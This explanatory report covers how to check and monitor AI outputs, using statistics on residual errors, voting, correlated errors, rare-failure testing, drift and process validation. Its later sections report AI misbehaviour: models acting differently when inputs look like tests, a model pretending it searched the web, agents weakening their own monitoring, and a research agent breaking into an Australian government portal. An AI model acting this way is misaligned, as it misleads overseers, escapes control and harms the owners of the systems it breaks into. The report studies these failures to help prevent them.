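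In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson writes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades. He notes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete symbolic description, so he is very sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

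Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it is hard to specify a complex goal without leaving a substantial gap between the specification and the intention, and that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once and world models that deliberately overestimate what the system could cause.

The critics' point explains why the Riemann proof could do without a world model. Numbers have only the properties that follow from their definitions. A payment system is fairly similar because people built it from written rules, so a proof about overdrafts could replace a lot of testing. But how a patient will respond to a wrong glucose reading is an empirical question, and a proof that depends on the answer is only as reliable as the clinical evidence.

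### Tests and source lookup

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with a known right answer. Testers need only the answers for the cases they choose, so they can work without a complete specification, but a test provides direct evidence only about those cases. Suppose the specification for leap years is right this time, but a model's program still treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The program would pass a test for every year from 1901 to 2099. A proof checker would reject any proof that the program meets the specification, because the program gets 2100 wrong.

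Where a test's expected answers come from also matters. If the model that wrote the program also writes its tests, one misreading of the task can cause both a bug and a test that accepts it. Independent tests avoid this problem, whether they come from a person or from an older, trusted program.

A program can check text by looking up its sources. It can compare quotations with the source document, as Suzuki's pipeline does, or search a catalogue for a citation's title, author or case number. Either check reliably exposes an invented reference if the document or catalogue is complete.

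A quotation check can't catch errors in the text it searches. If a model transcribes a scanned page and misreads 15 mg as 75 mg, a quotation with the wrong number will match the transcription. Even when the quotation is accurate, an expert has to judge whether it supports the label.

### How many errors remain after a check?

Three numbers determine the residual error rate, the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before the check, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the checker catches, and *g* the share of good outputs that it accepts. The residual error rate is

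$$r = \frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)g}$$

The numerator counts the wrong outputs that get through, and the denominator counts everything that gets through. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and the checker catches 90% of these and accepts 95% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Accepted | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
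| Rejected | 180 | 490 | 670 |

Of the 9,330 accepted outputs, 20 (about 0.21%) are wrong, which makes errors roughly nine times rarer than before the check. But 73% of the rejected outputs are right, so anyone who reviews them will mostly see good work and may start to approve it too quickly.

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on the error rate before the check as well as the checker's accuracy. If 20% of outputs were wrong instead of 2%, the same checker would leave 2.6% of accepted outputs wrong. If an organisation started using the system on harder documents, its residual error rate could rise more than tenfold with no change to the model or the checker.

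Many systems respond to a rejection by asking the model to try again. This works well if the errors are random, since the next draft will probably be right. But suppose the 200 wrong outputs come from cases that the model always gets wrong, and each draft has an independent 10% chance of getting past the checker. After ten attempts, the checker will have accepted a wrong draft in about 130 of the 200 cases. Nearly all the good cases will have passed as well, so about 1.3% of accepted outputs will be wrong. With unlimited attempts, the error rate returns to 2%, the same as with no checker. A sensible system would allow one or two retries and then send the case to a person.

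### Voting among several runs

An operator can also run the model several times and accept the most common answer. Suppose each of three runs has a 1% chance of giving the wrong label, and the errors are independent. In the worst case, where wrong runs always choose the same wrong label, the majority is wrong if two or three runs are wrong:

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

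That is about 0.03%, or one error in 3,400 instead of one in 100. The result depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If half of each run's errors were on cases that every run gets wrong, voting couldn't correct those errors, and adding more runs would barely help.

| Number of runs | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if every run shares half the errors |
|---|---|---|
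| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |

A fully deterministic model makes the same errors on every identical run, so voting can't improve its accuracy. In the earlier evidence from Mehta, majority voting added at most two points of accuracy, which suggests that ordinary agents also repeat many of their errors between runs.

Voting has nevertheless had one striking success. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and every move must be correct. Their system, MAKER, used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the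 next move and the new position.

For every move, MAKER collected answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand and no voting, a model has practically no chance of making a million moves without a mistake. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely, so longer tasks need only slightly more voting. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model, and every move was right.

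Even here, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. This happened on considerably more moves when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

MAKER reduced this problem by discarding any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Programs that repair formatting errors remove the second sign, and so does constrained decoding, which makes those errors impossible.

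The puzzle suits voting unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every step was small and of the same kind, and each position had one right move. A short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks people can divide this way. Judging whether a study satisfies a requirement may not split into steps that a model nearly always gets right.

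### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model from another company may repeat the first one's mistakes. Ordinary software has had a similar problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program, written independently by different people from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, perhaps because some inputs are hard for everyone.

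Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

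Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of those errors. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

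The models are old, and multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two good models will appear to share an error whenever the answer key is wrong. Still, the trend with accuracy is a reason not to assume that today's stronger models are more independent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two components that each fail once in *n* uses will fail together once in *n*² uses only if their failures are independent. Claiming that benefit for two language models requires measuring how often they fail together.

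### A second model as judge

A judge is a model that reads a request and another model's output and returns a verdict, often using written criteria. It can assess things that the other checkers can't, such as whether a passage supports the label "Satisfied". This makes it attractive for outputs that lack a formal specification or a known answer.

A checker is less effective when it makes the same errors as the model it checks. Kim and colleagues tested a simple judge that marks an answer right if it matches the judge's own. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly and the judge answers 80 correctly. Both are right on 65 and both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on nine of those 15 (60%), the judge accepts nine wrong answers along with the 65 right ones. It therefore estimates the model's accuracy at 74% instead of 70%, and 12% of the answers it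 accepts are wrong. It also rejects five right answers on questions it got wrong.

In the actual data, judges consistently overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. A small, cheap model used to check a large one will therefore tend to reject the large model's answers when only the large model is right. A judge that reads the other model's reasoning may do better than one that only compares answers, but these tests did not cover that.

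A model judge's error rate depends on the judge, the model it evaluates, and the task. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair of model and judge against answers known to be right. Repeating the verdicts can't replace this calibration, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

A judge's verdict is also a stochastic output, so people need a reason to trust it. A third model could grade the judge, but it may share the errors of the first two, and people would need a reason to trust its verdicts too. Proof checking avoids this regress because a proof checker can be small and precise enough for people to prove that it works. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model that decides whether a reason is convincing, partly because there is no formal definition of a convincing reason.

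Qualified people therefore have to grade a sample of outputs and compare their grades with the judge's. This gives estimates of *d* and *g* for the residual error formula, though often rough ones. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 500 contains only about ten wrong drafts. A judge that catches nine of the ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% (95% confidence interval). If it accepts 95% of the good drafts, the residual error rate could be anywhere from near zero to almost 1%. When the organisation replaces either model, the experts have to grade a new sample.

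## How low a failure rate can testing and monitoring demonstrate?

If experts grade 500 drafts that a checker has accepted and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.6%, because a system with that error rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty.

### The rule of three

If each output has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, then *n* outputs are all right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

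$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It is poor for very small *n*, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
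| 300,000 | 0.001% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The first two limits are Suzuki's, for five identical runs of a request and for 70 requests without a changed label. The 70 requests came from only 49 combinations of device and requirement, so if requests from the same combination behave alike, the second limit is closer to 6%. Demonstrating the 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy that the Princeton researchers want for high-stakes autonomous work would take 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million would then take about 4.7 million trials.

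The trials have to be independent, so repeating a request on a deterministic system adds no evidence. Somebody also has to recognise the failures. At the speed and price of Suzuki's server, one GPU could draft three million device judgments in about 54 days for roughly $2,900. An expert who spent ten minutes grading each draft would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. An automatic checker is faster, but if it catches only 90% of failures, the limit rises to 3.3/*n*. A clean test provides no evidence about kinds of error the checker can't detect, however many trials are run.

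The trials must also resemble real use, and tests of language models often don't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use, labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, in which case a clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

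### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades. A common requirement for critical flight systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

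In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

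Extrapolating from bug fixes doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini describe similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6, but the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12.

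Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either, because its benefit depends on independent failures. Suppose three versions of a program vote once a second, and each fails on one input in a million. The chance that the system fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million if the failures are independent, but could be as high as one in 100 if they are not. Testing can't determine which figure is right, because joint failures may occur far more often than the target allows and still be too rare to appear in tests.

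Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a reasonable observer should believe after a clean test. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure should expect the system to survive another *t* hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. A higher estimate is justified only if there were good reasons to trust the system before the test began.

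The evidence that a good development process supplies those reasons is limited by the same arithmetic. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all *n* of its past uses, the observer should expect the next one to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92% after ten successes out of ten. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a record of good process supports only modest claims, and that adding a failure-free test strengthens them only somewhat. An organisation that can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion by testing therefore can't make up the difference by citing its procedures.

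These arguments assume that the system fails at a constant rate and that the tester sees only its inputs and outputs. The limit does not apply to a proof that covers every input, provided that its specification is right. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems. The arguments about testing time also assume that a test runs at about the speed of real operation. Butler and Finelli point out that if a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because it does not apply to flight controls, but it does apply to many uses of language models. A manufacturer may need only a few hundred device judgments a month, and a GPU can produce more than that in an hour, so the bottleneck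 becomes grading them.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

### Testing on real conversations

OpenAI has enough traffic to run very large tests on realistic inputs. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take recent ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Other models grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders examine real traffic to check the forecast.

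Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the production data, although they had improved their method after the release. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the categories a developer most needs to know about.

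The size of the test also limits what it can detect. Williams and colleagues assumed that an audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 replies, they could expect to detect any kind that occurred in more than 0.003% of replies, or about one in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit almost seven times lower, but it assumes that a single case is enough for detection. They add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. ChatGPT handles enough conversations that such a failure would appear in use.

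### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling lets testers learn more about the failure rate from the same number of tests. They include more cases that are likely to fail than real use would produce, then give each of those results less weight to correct for the excess. If a certain kind of case makes up 2% of real inputs and 50% of the test, each failure of that kind counts as 0.04 of a failure.

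This works well when failures cluster, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that they often do. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into templates with about 100,000 variants each and gave them to three small models. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from variants with the fraction 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from variants in which one number was 35.

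Their method starts with random variants, shifts towards the values that produced failures, and repeats. To measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%, uniform sampling would need ten million trials. For the same precision, the new method cut the number of trials by a factor of 156 in the best case and by a factor of less than four in another. It also distinguished between models that would look equal on ordinary scores. On one template, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But the researchers knew the right answer to every variant, and the rates apply to an even mix of variants that no group of users would send. They also left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to observe.

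Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to the random variation between answers to one request. They sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would by sampling the original model directly.

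Their results show that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once at temperature 0. At temperature 1, with 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Ordinary rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low figure for one wording doesn't show that the probability is low for others. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of commercial services don't have, and relies on a model to judge which answers are harmful.

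Customers can use a method that needs only prompts and answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. To estimate how often answers exceed a high length limit, for example, a tester keeps the prompts with the longest 10% of answers, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. If 20% of answers exceed the limit after three such rounds, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from as few as 200 evaluations. But their program builds the prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

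### Extrapolating from the worst cases

With all these methods, testers must observe the failure at least occasionally or make it more likely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from failures that may not have happened yet. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be one in a million even if every answer so far has been fine. When the behaviour is producing a specific sentence, they can calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the sentence to appear.

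Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for the most extreme queries, it follows a straight line on a suitable scale:

$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it. Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the one-in-1,000 query has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time *n* grows tenfold, to 2.67 at one in 10,000 and 1.78 at one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing the behaviour, compared with 0.01% for the riskiest query in the test.

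The researchers tested this on older Claude models with up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real figure 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

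A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can be enough to decide whether to release a model. The bigger weakness is the assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to misuse a model adapt their requests to it. They also base their forecasts on only ten queries and checked the forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so the experiments don't show whether the line stays straight up to a billion queries. Angell and colleagues improve one part of the method by estimating the probability of any harmful answer, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a single fixed sentence.

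### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods guarantee an average error rate on future cases without assuming a particular shape for the tail. They require a set of graded cases and a score for each output, such as the model's stated confidence. The system accepts outputs that score above a threshold and passes the rest to a person.

Suppose experts have graded *n* drafts. An organisation sets the lowest threshold at which no more than *k* of those drafts are both accepted and wrong. If the next draft comes from the same source as the graded ones, then

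$$P(\text{next draft is accepted and wrong}) \le \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

This holds because the new draft is equally likely to hold any place among all *n* + 1. Even if it is accepted and wrong, the whole set contains at most *k* + 1 such drafts at that threshold, so the chance that the new one is among them is at most (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 999 graded drafts and a target of 1%, *k* can be 9. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the system then accepts fewer drafts.

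This method still needs a large sample. Even with *k* = 0, the lowest failure rate it can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), so guaranteeing one in a million requires about a million graded cases. That is fewer than the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the sets of cases that experts might have graded. An organisation with an unrepresentative set could have a higher failure rate than the one guaranteed.

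The 1% is also a share of all drafts, including those the system passes to a person. If the system accepts only 40% of drafts, up to 2.5% of the accepted ones can be wrong. If drafts from scanned documents make up a tenth of the total and contain all the errors, up to 10% of them can be accepted and wrong. A misspelt name and a dangerous approval also count equally in the average, unless the organisation grades errors by severity.

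The guarantee holds only while future cases resemble past ones. A manufacturer that begins to assess infusion pumps can't rely on a threshold set with glucose meters, and it can't detect the problem from the calculation alone.

### Drift and silent changes

Test results apply only to the system tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a bug fix can introduce a worse fault, and that only a long period without failures restores confidence. A new model version raises the same doubt on a larger scale. An organisation grading 1,000 outputs a day would need more than eight years to collect three million, but Suzuki notes that providers retire hosted models at a few months' notice.

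Between tests, an organisation can watch for drift, a gradual or sudden change in a system's inputs or outputs. One simple monitor counts the labels. In Suzuki's main run, 380 of the 776 judgments were Satisfied, 356 were Cannot determine and 40 were Not satisfied. If a manufacturer processed a similar batch every month, chance alone would make the Not satisfied count vary with a standard deviation of about 6. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off if the count fell below 22 or rose above 58. Another 15 drafts could wrongly become Not satisfied without triggering it. The monitor would also miss errors that cancel out in the counts, and a month of unusually poor documents could trigger the alarm even if the model had not changed.

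Tighter limits cause more false alarms. A weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year. With limits set at three standard deviations, that chance is about 13%. Real traffic is also less stable than this calculation assumes. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category of misbehaviour varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI updated the model's instructions.

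Monitoring the error rate directly requires graded outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 4%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, experts would need to grade about 1,140 drafts before the increase and as many after it.

A provider can also change a model without telling anyone. Repeating fixed test cases exposes a change at once if the service is deterministic, but otherwise the evidence is statistical. In Suzuki's tests, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed labels overnight. If a request had even odds of getting either of two labels, five runs of one followed by five of the other, in either order, would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The text of two answers to the same request also differed 1% to 9% of the time within a day, but 18% to 52% of the time across the two days. Something in the service had probably changed, though Suzuki's measurements can't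 show what.

### How many alarms are real?

An output classifier is a model that reads each output and raises an alarm if it looks unacceptable. Suppose one output in 100,000 is bad, and the classifier catches 95% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the good ones. Out of ten million outputs:

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
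| Alarms | 95 | 10,000 | 10,095 |

Only 0.94% of the alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. In general, if *b* is the share of outputs that are bad, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

Improving detection from 95% to 100% would hardly change this. Half the alarms would be real only if the false alarm rate fell to about one in 105,000. The same classifier is much more useful against more common problems. Williams and colleagues measured 63 cases of harassment and 3.7 cases of disallowed self-harm content per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At those rates, about 38% of harassment alarms and 3.4% of self-harm alarms would be real.

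Their figures also show that a false alarm rate below 0.1% is achievable. If the self-harm grader had wrongly flagged 0.1% of good replies, it would have reported about 100 cases per 100,000 replies even in harmless traffic. It reported 3.7, so its false alarm rate was at most 0.0037%, even if every case it flagged was a mistake. However, the grader was GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, which is expensive to run on every reply. The 3.7 figure also doesn't measure how many bad replies the grader missed.

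A classifier that uses little compute can therefore check every output and pass the ones it flags to a model that uses more. Suppose the second model confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. It would pass on about 86 real alarms and 500 false ones, so about 15% would be real. But the pair would catch only 86% of bad outputs, compared with 95% for the first alone. If the second model tends to be wrong about the same outputs as the first, the gain is smaller.

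A monitor must also keep running. According to an October 2026 ABC News report, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

Even with a good monitor, someone has to deal with the alarms. At five minutes each, the 10,095 alarms in the first example would take about 840 hours to review, and a reviewer would see roughly a hundred harmless outputs for every bad one. Slow responses also let harm build up. Suppose a faulty update causes an agent to send 20 wrong payments a day. If the monitor raises an alarm within the hour but nobody reads it for a week, the agent sends 140 wrong payments. The agent sends more if the person who reads the alarm needs another department's permission to stop it. An organisation that relies on a monitor has to make someone responsible for responding to alarms and give that person the power to stop the payments.

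## What does organisational process add to technical controls?

A product can pass every check and still be faulty because of how it was made. A heart valve manufacturer received complaints that the valves' wire frames were breaking in use. Every valve had met its specifications for material and dimensions, but machining had left microscopic scratches on the frames, which then broke from fatigue. The FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) describes this case and explains why the agency, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, does not rely on inspecting finished products alone.

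### From medicines to software

People still quote the guideline's statement that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product". One reason is that some tests can cover only a sample. A sterility test, for example, uses up the vial. If one vial in 1,000 were contaminated, about 98% of batches would pass a test of 20 vials. Other faults are hard to see. Inspectors missed a bad weld in an infant warmer; only destructive testing or expensive equipment could have revealed it.

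The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to validate the process. They write down in advance how they will run it, what they will measure and which results they will accept. Then they run it repeatedly, including under the worst conditions they intend to allow, such as the lowest temperature and fullest load in a steriliser. If it works under those conditions, they have grounds to trust the vials they haven't tested.

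For medicines, the FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) extends this over a product's whole life. A manufacturer designs the process, shows it works at commercial scale, and keeps checking it during production. It should find out what makes the product vary, measure how much it varies, and control the variation in proportion to the risk. The guidance doesn't rule out a process whose results vary. For device judgments, it would mean knowing how often labels change between runs, why they change, and what could happen if a wrong label got through.

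The comparison with medicines is limited because the documents a model reads vary much more than the vials in a batch. In 1987 the FDA accepted that validation may have limited use for products made one at a time, and it expected much more extensive testing of the products themselves. A judgment on one particular meter is partly a one-off product. Even in making the classic argument for process, the FDA wrote that product testing plays a major role in almost all cases, and that good validation may reduce the need for it.

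Copies of a program are identical, so a design error in one is in all of them, and no test is long enough to show that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software, therefore prescribes development and verification activities. Its five levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26.

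One Level A objective concerns test coverage. Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers may open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. A test with both conditions true and another with both false would exercise both outcomes. Level A also requires tests that show each condition matters by itself, such as pulling the lever in the air. A program that ignored the wheels would pass the first two tests and fail that one. But DO-178C states explicitly that a level does not imply any particular failure rate.

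### What each part contributes

A checker can compare an output with a specification, but people have to decide what the system is for. Someone has to decide that the drafting system handles glucose meters but not infusion pumps, and that it can draft judgments for experts but not approve anything. These decisions determine which tests are relevant and how good the results must be. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, recommends setting reliability thresholds according to the use, with higher thresholds for agents that act without a person's approval.

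*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) calls such a decision an operational envelope. The envelope lists the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and its degree of autonomy. In their example, a financial compliance agent may flag a suspicious transaction but not approve a loan. A permission rule can enforce that limit once someone has set it.

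Someone also has to decide which errors are tolerable. Suppose one version of the drafting system wrongly returns Satisfied for 10 of 1,000 judgments and needlessly returns Cannot determine for another 10. A more cautious version wrongly returns Satisfied only twice but needlessly returns Cannot determine 100 times. The cautious version makes about five times as many errors. But if a wrong Satisfied takes 50 hours of rework and a needless Cannot determine takes half an hour, its errors require 150 hours of work, compared with 505 for the first version. Tests don't supply those hourly figures, and harm to a patient doesn't convert neatly into hours.

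Acceptance criteria should also be set before testing, because a team that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the results meet. The FDA wants the relevant departments to approve the criteria before the validation runs begin, and expects a documented scientific reason for leaving out any data.

Test results are good evidence only if the developers haven't fitted the system to the test. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on the same 100 graded cases, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. If their scores vary independently, the best will typically score about 95% by luck. A scoring program will report this as an improvement. The remedy is for a separate group to keep test cases that the developers never see. Access permissions can enforce the separation, but someone first has to decide who belongs to which group.

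Change control deals with assumptions that nobody has tested. In one of the FDA's examples, a firm switches to another type of blender and assumes that it works like the old one. The mixing may then be uneven, making the tablets differ significantly in potency. The FDA suggests naming people who review each change and decide what to revalidate. Rerunning old test cases is a useful part of revalidation, but it can't show which new cases the change has made important. For example, if a manufacturer starts to accept scanned documents, its plain-text test cases will all still pass.

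Responsibility gives particular people a reason to look for faults and the authority to act on them. At a Vietnamese commercial bank, Tuan and Sanyal tried out a screening agent in shadow mode, running it alongside the normal work without letting it decide anything. The agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A simulated test exposed the rule. The bank had good reason to want that test, because it, rather than the agent's vendor, would have been legally liable for a missed match.

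Finally, the organisation has to decide when it will stop using a system. It's easier to agree on this beforehand than during a failure, when stopping means missing deadlines. A manufacturer could decide, for example, that two confirmed wrong approvals in a month will halt the drafting system until someone finds the cause. A program can count the errors and switch the system off. But the manufacturer can continue the work without the system only if it still employs enough experts to do it by hand.

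### What incident reporting is for

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

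| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
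| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | 92 |

A checker that read only the agent's findings on medical spending might have found no problem, because stolen figures can be accurate. A monitor on the agent's actions could have caught the break-in as it happened. Since both controls either failed or were missing, the only protection left was for OpenAI to discover the break-in and tell the people affected.

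They needed to know because only they could repair the portal. The flaw let an outsider run commands on the server without an account or password. It was still there 88 days after the breach, and anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI had known for about a month of that time.

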